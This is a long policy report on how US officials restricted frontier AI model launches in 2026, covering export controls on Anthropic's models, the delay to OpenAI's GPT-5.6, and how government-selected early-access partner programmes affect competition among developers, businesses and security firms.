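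Anthropic's July revenue was well below the $80 billion a year that the most optimistic investors had projected, and businesses spent only about 75% as much on Fable 5 that month as on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the evidence suggests that the main reason was price rather than government action. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Sol cost $5 and $30. Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5, released in late July, had overtaken Fable 5 in business spending by late August. By then, the analysts and investors Hammond spoke to considered political uncertainty a secondary reason.

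Data retention rules may have slowed Fable 5's adoption, but this shouldn't be counted as an effect of the government's restrictions, because Anthropic set the rules itself. Hammond reports that Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, thought rules "imposed by the Trump administration" had slowed adoption. But Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that it had required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this carried "real costs for us with customers". It had announced the requirement before the directive arrived.

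By autumn, the effect of the June restrictions is almost impossible to separate from other factors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, a little less than the 50% growth that Landymore reported for OpenAI. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker quarter to the data retention rule, users' dislike of several Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and does not list the export controls as a cause.

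Neither company was publicly traded in June, so share prices can't show how investors reacted. The forecaster FutureSearch estimated the damage with a financial model. After the controls ended, it raised its pessimistic valuation of Anthropic from about $627 billion to nearly $720 billion and moved the date it expected the company to go public from December to November. Its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. By this estimate, the episode made a very bad outcome for Anthropic more likely without changing the expected outcome much.

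In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warns investors that similar government actions could happen again and could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Prospectuses list a wide range of possible risks, so the warning is not a forecast, but it describes something that had already happened. A bank choosing between Claude and Gemini could also read it.

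### Did testing remain voluntary?

Critics objected to how the government had imposed the two restrictions. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." The Center for American Progress called the result a de facto licensing system, but said that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objected to the secrecy and the absence of rules, given the administration's record of retaliating against opponents. Even on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that the government *should* be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

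OpenAI's compliance two weeks later fits the critics' account well, but Anthropic's case fits it less well because Anthropic had not refused anything. It had an agreement with CAISI and had worked with the government on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and officials shut the model down anyway. A developer that accepts testing to avoid a penalty benefits only if testing makes the penalty less likely, and in June testing did not protect Anthropic, the only firm that needed protection. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon may be part of the reason.

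The episode gave developers less reason to trust that pre-release testing would protect a launch, and more reason to ask officials directly before setting a date. OpenAI did this in June, when it showed the government its plans and the models' abilities ahead of time. Officials limited the launch before it happened, which is better for a company with customers to keep than having the product recalled afterwards.

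### Later releases

Between July and early December, neither firm appears to have faced another export control directive or a publicly announced federal limit on a launch. Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, according to Willison, about three weeks after Fable 5's return and before officials finished the August framework. There seems to be no public account of whether the government reviewed Opus 5, or Anthropic's November models, before customers got them.

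OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in stages on September 3. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Unlike GPT-5.6, it reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, the first model to do so. *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (ITmedia NEWS, 2026) reported that OpenAI opened it to some organisations first and restricted its security features to defensive work. OpenAI would release the more advanced functions gradually through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

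As in June, OpenAI released the model to a small group first and everyone else later, but this time it presented the stages as its own precaution against misuse. Officials requested no changes after testing Astra, so they seem to have resisted a more dangerous model less than they had resisted GPT-5.6. The agencies had a finished framework by then, and OpenAI may have learned to propose the kind of launch officials would otherwise ask for. If it did, the government's influence on release dates is now harder to see, because a delay the developer plans itself never appears as a restriction.

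There is also no sign that the federal government intervened in the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra or the November release of GPT-6.2. The only reported intervention involving Anthropic in those months was the White House's short-lived September request to delay British testing.

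## Are all five firms treated alike?

Since May 2026, officials have openly restricted models from only two of the five firms, Anthropic and OpenAI, and they treated Anthropic more harshly. Google limited the release of its strongest model itself, and no federal delay is publicly known at Microsoft or xAI. Timing probably explains most of the difference, since Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to build models whose hacking skill alarmed officials. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may help explain why it received an order and OpenAI a request, but there isn't enough public evidence to be sure.

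| Firm | CAISI agreement | Main releases since May 2026 | Known government test or delay | What the firm said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June), Opus 5 (July) | Testing before the June launch, then export controls that took both June models offline | The same standard would halt launches across the industry |
| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | GPT-5.6 (June), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 (November) | 13-day limit on GPT-5.6; test of Astra, with no changes requested | Such limits should not become the default |
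| Google | May 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (September), Carbon (October), Neon (November) | Early government access to Argon; 13-day partner stage | Models this strong need a phased release |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | MAI Cyber 1 Flash (July), seven MAI models (November) | None found | Testing at the frontier should be compulsory |
| xAI | May 2026 | Grok 4.5 (July) | None found | No statement found |

"None found" doesn't show whether a review took place. CAISI doesn't publish a full list of the American models it tests, and DiMolfetta reported that the NSA official who described the new programme in August did not name the participants. A developer that passes a review without delay has little reason to mention it, so officials could have tested Grok for weeks without outsiders knowing.

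### Google

On September 30, Kavukcuoglu announced Google's first new flagship generation in nearly a year in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Mills reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026) that only a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders could use it at first. Google was taking part in the government's voluntary process and planned to widen access after more testing. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu announced that everyone could use the model.

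Argon's partner stage lasted 13 days, the same as the limit on GPT-5.6. OpenAI had complained about its limit, but Google presented its own as good practice. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Google as saying that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach". The partners got access through Google's own early-access scheme for defenders, described in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Neither news report suggests that officials asked for the limit. But Google had seen what happened to two rivals in June, and may have volunteered a limit that it expected officials to request.

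Google's account is also relevant to whether a developer's own staff lose access to a model during a review, as one reading of the August framework implies. Tulsee Doshi, who runs Gemini products at Google DeepMind, told Axios that Google employees had tried Argon "in recent weeks" and that many relied on it for their hardest coding and research problems. If officials had the model during those weeks, their review did not stop Google from using it. But Google did not say when the government received Argon, so the review may not have overlapped with the employees' use.

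Google lost far more time to its own problems than to any known review. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May that the next major model would arrive in June. That model, which most observers expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, never came out, and Mills attributes the delay partly to poor morale at Google DeepMind. The wait for a new flagship ran at least three months past the promised date, compared with 19 days offline for Fable 5. Because of the delay, Google also had no new top model for officials to restrict in June.

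According to *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon followed on October 28. That was 28 days after Argon's first release. If the government used its full 30 days to review Carbon before launch, it must have received the model before Argon reached its partners. A shorter review, or none, seems more likely, but officials could have tested both models at once.

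### Microsoft

Microsoft is becoming a direct competitor of OpenAI, whose models it sells. The two firms' revised terms leave Microsoft free to compete with OpenAI, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). In *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, calls self-sufficiency a long-term mission. By October, Microsoft's AI chief was telling staff that the company had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power (Ehsan, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's*).

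As Microsoft's own models improve, the company has less to lose as a seller of OpenAI's models when officials delay one, and more to gain as a competitor. Google is in a similar position with Anthropic, because Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists Claude models alongside Gemini.

Hacking ability alone may not explain which models officials restrict. In July, Microsoft released MAI Cyber 1 Flash, a model for finding and repairing software flaws. CBINEWS's *微软AI安全新方案* (2026) gives Microsoft's results on CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. MDASH, the Microsoft system that runs the new model together with OpenAI's older GPT-5.4, scored 95.95%, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials had restricted those two models weeks earlier, but there is no known restriction on MDASH.

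The comparison makes Microsoft's model look more capable than it is. MDASH combines two models with software built for this one job, and GPT-5.4 handles the roughly 10% of queries that the smaller model doesn't. Finding and patching a flaw is also different from breaking into a network. Microsoft had also already restricted access to the model, as a worried official might have asked it to do. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card*, customers could use the model only inside MDASH and with extra approval, because attackers could use the same skills.

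Microsoft repeated the pattern in November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beat GPT-6 Astra on a related benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* shows a narrow margin, with Microsoft's model scoring 92.3% against 91.5% for a larger rival, apparently Astra, that used half the reasoning budget. Microsoft left out 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with its training data. Microsoft will again offer the model only within its own security products, starting in mid-December.

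The government can also use these tools itself, which gives it another reason to want them available. *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government* (Phillips, 2026) offered MDASH to US agencies in September as a way to find flaws in their software faster.

Microsoft has publicly supported testing throughout. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quotes its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, who expected the May agreement to include joint work on testing Microsoft's frontier models and safeguards. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing before release at the "true frontier". Microsoft's models might often fall outside such a rule. For example, it advertises MAI Code 2 as slightly worse than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and much cheaper.

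### xAI

Grok 4.5 reached the public soon after the June restrictions. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported on June 28 that employees of Musk's companies had begun testing it, and PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) gave July 9 as the date of general release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone the same day. Musk himself appears to have set the limits on Grok during those 11 days.

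Musk claimed that early tests put Grok 4.5 close to Anthropic's Claude Opus and perhaps ahead of it. Opus was the class of model below Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and officials left Opus on sale throughout June. Even if Musk was right, then, Grok 4.5 may not have been good enough at hacking to worry officials. But his comparison covered general performance, so it is weak evidence about hacking.

xAI would suffer more than its rivals from routine 30-day reviews. Musk promised a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of 2026. If each one exceeded the government's threshold and officials used all their time, xAI would always have a model under review. An official who wanted to help or hurt xAI could therefore do a lot merely by working quickly or slowly.

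xAI also belongs to SpaceX, which launches satellites and astronauts for the government. Officials can put pressure on SpaceX through those contracts, but they also depend on its rockets, so a fight would be expensive for both sides. Anthropic had no comparable hold over the government when its own dispute began.

### The technical explanation

The restrictions came in roughly the order the firms built alarming models. Anthropic was first with Mythos, OpenAI followed with Sol in June, and Google had no comparable flagship until the end of September. The restrictions also became milder. Fable 5 was withdrawn, GPT-5.6 had a limited preview, and Google apparently chose its own partner stage. Officials were still inventing a procedure in June and had one by August, which would explain the sequence without any favouritism.

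This explanation can also account for some of the difference between the two June cases. Officials could ask OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 because it had not yet been released, but Anthropic was already selling Fable 5 when they heard about the jailbreak.

Anthropic's technical lead over its competitors explains why officials looked at it first, but not why their order was so blunt. They could have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 or to block the jailbreak by a deadline. Instead, they imposed export controls that applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

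### The political explanation

Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months by then. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed in February, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or use for spying. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

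Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. O'Brien reported that the litigation was still under way in late June, and in August the Center for American Progress described the administration as still fighting for the designation in court.

The dispute affects competition whether or not it is connected with testing. A company that sells to the Pentagon has reason to avoid Claude while the designation is in doubt, and Anthropic's rivals have filled the gap. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* reported in September that the military was adopting special versions of both chatbots. These sales may be worth more to OpenAI and xAI than a few days' difference in a review.

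Some of the hostility was personal. David Sacks complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "spiked the cortisol level, got everyone really worried" about Mythos, O'Brien reported. Collin Burns, who briefly directed CAISI, had ties to Anthropic that had also worried the White House.

Other firms have friendlier relations with Trump, though few of those relations are simple. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect him in 2024 and ran his cost-cutting drive, then publicly fell out with him in 2025. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI's Sam Altman each gave $1 million to Trump's second inauguration. On June 17, five days after the directive against Anthropic, Trump talked with Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis at a G7 meeting in France.

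Nine days after that conversation, officials limited OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, anyway. This is the best evidence against simple favouritism, because the delay may have hurt OpenAI as much as the export controls hurt Anthropic. An administration trying to help OpenAI would have left GPT-5.6 unrestricted so that it could take customers from Fable 5. Officials also lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute continued, and Amodei signed the White House accord with the other executives in September.

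The administration denies picking winners. On the day OpenAI announced its limited launch, the White House said it was continuing to work with frontier developers on the challenges of the technology, and an official later denied that the White House approves releases. In the Pentagon dispute, the administration argues that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. That is a reasonable position for a customer, which can buy from someone else, but it does not clearly justify treating the supplier as a security threat.

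Officials' hostility toward Anthropic probably affected how they treated the company more than whether they acted. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. But officials who already distrusted Anthropic would have been quicker to assume a jailbreak was serious and slower to accept the company's reassurances, even if nobody ordered retaliation.

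### What would tell the two explanations apart?

The NSA's classified benchmark scores, with dates, would help most in deciding between the technical and political explanations. If Grok 4.5 or MDASH scored as high as Fable 5 and officials allowed its release, the technical explanation would be hard to defend. Much lower scores for both would greatly weaken the political explanation.

Letters and emails from the days before June 12 could explain why officials used the harsher method. They might show whether officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 before ordering it to, and whether anyone involved in the Pentagon dispute took part in the decision.

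Officials' responses to similar faults offer another comparison. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 led to that model's withdrawal, but no federal restriction on GPT-5.5 is known to have followed the British jailbreak of its hacking safeguards. The difference may not reflect unequal treatment, because GPT-5.5 was a weaker model. A fairer comparison would need two equally capable models with equally serious faults.

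Google's dealings with the Pentagon may be closer to a controlled test. Host (2026) reported in April, in *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings*, that the two were discussing a contract with limits on how the military could use Gemini. If the Pentagon accepted from Google the limits it had refused from Anthropic, it probably objected to Anthropic rather than to the limits. If it made Google drop them, officials could claim with some justification that they treat all firms the same.

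Release dates alone aren't enough to show whether the government treats all five firms alike. Officials are known to have restricted launches by only two firms, and two cases are consistent with almost any explanation. Evidence of unequal treatment would be much stronger if one firm's reviews repeatedly took 25 days and a rival's took 10 for models of similar ability.

### What stops an official from favouring one firm?

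A developer that suspects unfair treatment first has to find out how its rivals were treated, which is difficult when reviews are confidential. It can then seek four kinds of protection, all of which have large gaps.

Federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take part in a matter that affects their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. A decision about one company's model would normally count as such a matter, but agencies can grant waivers. The law also does not apply to the president or vice president, so it would not stop a scenario imagined by the Center for American Progress, in which a president holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in. Because the law covers only financial interests, an official who dislikes Amodei or admires Musk does not violate it.

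Trump has suggested that the government might own stakes in leading AI companies on the public's behalf, O'Brien reported. This would add a new kind of conflict of interest, because officials would be reviewing products from firms the government partly owned alongside products from firms it didn't. They would have an incentive to favor the partly owned firms even if no official profited personally.

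The First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for its opinions, so a court could block a restriction if the developer proved that its criticism of the government caused it. The March ruling for Anthropic shows that a judge can intervene within weeks. Export controls are harder to challenge because the main statute behind them, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably. A developer would have to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers. If officials only make a request, as they did to OpenAI, there may be nothing for a judge to block.

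Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, can demand documents and question staff without waiting for a lawsuit. The Commerce Department, which issued the June directive, and the Defense Department each have one. Inspectors general can expose favouritism but can't reverse a decision. They are also less independent than they were, because Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

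Congress has the most power and has used little of it. Its committees can hold hearings and subpoena the August framework, the June letters and the dates of each review. But a subpoena generally needs the support of a committee's majority, and members of the president's party have little reason to investigate him. Several senators have written to the administration for information, according to the Center for American Progress, but letters from individual senators don't compel an answer. The Center wants any restriction on a model to come with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. It also suggested that if this Congress would not hold hearings, the next one, which convenes in January 2027, should make them a top priority.

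## Do companies chosen as early users gain an edge?

Security companies probably gain the most, because they can build products on models that their competitors can't use. Banks and other businesses get time to repair their own systems, but not much if the partner stage is short. Rival developers Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, but there is little sign that it helped them catch up. The White House has reportedly had a say in who gets early access since June, though it denies this. It appears to have published neither a list of early users nor its criteria.

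### Project Glasswing

The June order lets developers and the government choose trusted partners together, but Anthropic was already choosing its own before then. It started Project Glasswing on April 7 so that defenders could find and fix software flaws before attackers had a model as capable as Mythos. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners: the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

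Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, or about $2 million per organisation if split equally. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5. Partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, according to a summary of the model's system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic expected them to share what they learned with one another as far as they could.

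In June, Anthropic invited another 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and telecom companies and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that the partners moved to Mythos 5 on June 9.

Since October 6, Anthropic has run an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, and security teams apply for the level that suits their work. Glasswing members are moving to the "Specialized Access" level.

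### Daybreak

OpenAI announced its own programme, Daybreak, on May 11. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* lists Cloudflare, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Oracle, Akamai, Fortinet and Zscaler among the launch partners. Daybreak began with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so verified members mainly gained looser safeguards rather than earlier access. In August OpenAI gave some members GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version "less likely to refuse higher-risk tasks", according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Accenture, IBM and Sophos joined at about the same time.

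Daybreak is more openly commercial than Glasswing was at its launch. ITPro reported in June that partners could use GPT-5.5, with the looser safeguards, in the security products and services they provide. Companies apply through a form. OpenAI contacts those whose work fits the programme, and its engineers help them build a product. A partner can also run the model on a client's behalf, with the partner's trained staff operating it while "customers receive the outcome", as OpenAI puts it.

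Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* pointed out that OpenAI launched this partner programme while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks belonged to both companies' programmes, so they still had a capable model when the government's directive cut off Mythos 5. Getting early access from Anthropic evidently hadn't kept them from working with OpenAI.

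### Who picks the partners?

The best evidence that officials choose early users comes from June. The government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American organisations before anyone else could regain access, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Glasswing's foreign members had to wait at least four more days. Washington also approved the 20 or so companies that first received GPT-5.6, according to Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026).

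On July 17 CNBC reported, in an article that ChinaTechNews reposted, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. One source said that developers would need explicit government approval for their choice of partners in future launches. A White House official replied that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) sided with CNBC's sources and described a shift of power from the developers to the government.

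A CNBC source also said that the approvals would run through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched on July 14. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws from government and industry, ranks them by urgency and coordinates repairs. The White House's announcement (2026) doesn't mention approving access to models, and the law firm K&L Gates (2026) treats the clearinghouse as separate from the order's review framework. The source may have known of an unannounced plan, but the published documents don't support this part of the story.

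Gold Eagle could still favour its members in a smaller way, since a company that hears about a flaw first can repair it first. SC Media reported in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) that Anthropic was likely to take part, and that the administration had not specified who would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but expected some help in deciding which flaws to fix first.

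The August framework left unclear who qualified for early access. Axios could not establish which partners would get it, or whether they could include foreign governments. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that people outside the administration were confused about it.

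On October 4 Trump announced another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. The government still did not release a list of early users. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA had no visible role in the new force. That could matter to community banks and rural hospitals, because the June order directed CISA to help them get these models. On October 1 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry, according to Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*. His own office had asked OpenAI in June to restrict GPT-5.6.

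As of early December, officials appear not to have published a list of partners or criteria for choosing them. The companies' own programmes kept growing, though CNBC had thought their future was in doubt. OpenAI added Daybreak partners in August, and Anthropic invited applications in October without mentioning government approval. Officials may have approved these changes privately, or they may control access only in the weeks before a covered model's general release, leaving developers free to decide who gets looser safeguards afterwards.

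### What can a rival learn from early use?

Anthropic had a good reason to give competitors early access. Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Microsoft, Google and Apple make most of those. If Anthropic had excluded Microsoft, the company best placed to repair Windows would have lacked the best tool for doing so.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold participants access to the model through their cloud services, so they stood to earn money from a model that competed with their own. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced access through Amazon's service on the first day.

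OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not among the named launch partners. The published lists of Daybreak partners are incomplete, but they do not include Google, Anthropic or xAI. OpenAI did not name the first 20 users of GPT-5.6, so a competitor could have been one of them.

An engineer at Google who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview for two months would have learned which tasks it handled without help, where it made mistakes and how much computing it needed. Google could use that knowledge to set targets for Gemini. A rival could also save the model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Distillation would hurt Anthropic much more, since it could give the rival's model some of Mythos Preview's skill.

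Anthropic's standard commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models, and OpenAI's terms are similar. If Glasswing's partners accepted the same terms, distillation and any use outside cybersecurity would breach their contracts. Contracts are much less effective at stopping engineers from using what they remember. But Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test scores in April, so rivals without access knew roughly what they had to beat.

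Later releases suggest that early use gave other developers little advantage. Google had Mythos Preview from April but released no comparable flagship until the end of September. OpenAI, with no known access, matched Mythos Preview on one test of hacking skill by late June. Microsoft's case is less clear. It released a competing security system in July, three months after joining Glasswing, and its engineers could have compared their work with Mythos Preview in that time. But no public evidence connects the system to anything they learned from Anthropic.

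### What does a developer lose when officials choose?

A developer can reward its best customers with early access. CNBC noted that when Anthropic and OpenAI chose early users themselves, they had often included large business customers. A bank that gets a model two months before its competitors has a reason to spend more with that developer, and its engineers tell the developer what to fix.

A local water utility needs the protection more than that bank does, but it will probably buy less from the developer and send back less technical feedback. If officials replaced the bank with the utility, Anthropic would lose more than Google, because Anthropic depends more on selling to businesses.

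The loss changes the competition between developers only if some lose more than others. If officials gave every developer the same list, no developer could use early access to attract customers, and none would fall behind for that reason. If they approved Google's choices within a day but argued with Anthropic over each name, Google could make customers a better offer. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned about this kind of discretion in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. He thinks unclear criteria and a government role in choosing partners could let officials use the system as a weapon against companies.

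That danger extends to the customers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised companies that want to become trusted partners to "engage carefully" with the government. A large bank already has staff in Washington who can do that, but a small one usually doesn't.

### Banks, security firms and the length of the head start

The head start has varied a great deal.

| Model given to partners | First announced access | General release | Head start |
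|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | June 9, as Fable 5 | 63 days |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | October 13 | 13 days |

Suppose the model can find 80 serious flaws in a bank's own software, and the bank needs 60 days to repair them at a steady pace. With a 63-day head start, the bank finishes before the public gets the model, but with 13 days it repairs only about 17 of the flaws. An early-access stage short enough to give the bank little advantage over its competitors is therefore too short for most of the defensive work.

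Much of the benefit also reaches the bank's competitors. Anthropic's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Once the maintainers fixed these flaws, anyone who installed the updates was safer. Only repairs to the bank's private code give it an advantage over competitors. A company that is slow to install updates may even be worse off, because attackers can study a published repair to work out the flaw.

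A security company with early access can sell a service built on a model that its competitors can't legally use in the same way, and that advantage continues after general release. Fable 5's safeguards passed riskier security requests to a weaker model, while Glasswing's members had Mythos 5 without that limit. A security firm outside Glasswing and Daybreak could therefore still have the inferior tool months after the launch.

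Daybreak narrows the gap between banks because those that aren't partners can pay CrowdStrike or Accenture to run the model for them. CrowdStrike's smaller competitors lose those customers, so the gap between security firms widens.

### Has anyone measured the gain?

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) recalled that news of Mythos in March had pulled down the shares of cybersecurity companies. Investors presumably feared that the model would replace some of these companies' products. About two weeks later, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were using it themselves. The earlier fall in share prices doesn't measure the value of becoming a partner.

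The partners' own statements are weak evidence too. Akamai, for example, told OpenAI that it was "encouraged by the early capabilities" of GPT-5.5 and looked forward to evaluating how it could use them. Akamai was expressing a hope, and its statement appears on a page meant to recruit more partners.

A good measurement would compare partners with similar companies that applied and were turned away, by how many serious flaws they repaired, how many break-ins they suffered, and how fast sales of their security products grew. Comparing partners with all other companies would exaggerate the gain. Anthropic chose Cisco and JPMorganChase because they were already large and important, so they would probably have done well without Mythos.

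### A short list or open criteria?

Each additional user gives attackers another way to reach a model. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance each month, an invented figure, of letting a criminal use its access, perhaps through a stolen password. The chance of this happening at least once in a month is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 63% with 1,000. This is why a developer with a dangerous model would start with a few dozen organisations whose software many others depend on.

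This argument justifies a short list but not secret selection criteria. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A company could check whether it qualified, and a rejected one could cite the criteria when contesting the decision. Officials could still keep the partners' names confidential to avoid giving attackers a list of targets. Tech Policy Press cites export controls on computer chips as a precedent, since the government screens those products by public measures such as processor speed.

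Published criteria would also make the list longer. If JPMorganChase qualified because it runs a large payment network, several of its competitors would qualify too, and each of them would add to the risk of a leak. Officials could limit that risk by admitting competitors on the same day, in small groups, starting with the industries where a successful attack would do the most harm. Some industries would still wait longer than others, but no bank would get the model weeks before another that met the same standard.

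## Does the system favour large developers over small, open-weight and foreign ones?

Large developers know more about the review rules and can pay for a review more easily, but they also bear most of the delay. Makers of open-weight models, including Chinese developers only a few months behind the leaders, can release without waiting. A small developer whose closed model is good enough to need a review would have the most reason to complain. Evidence from medicine, which has decades of experience with approval before sale, is mixed. The first company in a market has waited longer than its followers for approval of medical devices, but less time for approval of drugs.

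### What insiders know and what a review costs

The administration showed the draft framework to selected large firms in August. It generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Stan (2026) summed up the complaint about the rules in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*: "The companies that have read them are the big ones."

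An outsider could lose time even if officials treated everyone equally once testing began. If two developers each need 30 days of testing, but one first spends three weeks finding out whom to contact and what to submit, it will finish three weeks after its rival.

A review also has costs that depend little on a firm's size. The developer needs engineers to help the testers, a secure way to deliver the model, staff with security clearances to discuss classified results, and lawyers to negotiate confidentiality terms. If all this cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, it would equal 0.02% of OpenAI's revenue but 10% of a start-up's revenue of $100 million. A start-up would also struggle to match the computing power that Anthropic promised government testers in June.

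These costs probably keep few firms out of the market, though. A company that can train a frontier model has already raised far more than $10 million. Lost time and uncertainty are likely to hurt it more than the expense.

### The September letter

Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was signed by groups ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They also wanted Congress to see the framework while it works on AI legislation, and sent copies of the letter to the leaders of both parties.

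On competition, they argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could distort the market, entrench those companies' models and "enable regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation had compared AI with banking in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. It said that auditors outside a bank need to know what counts as a violation, and customers need to know that the bank must meet strong standards.

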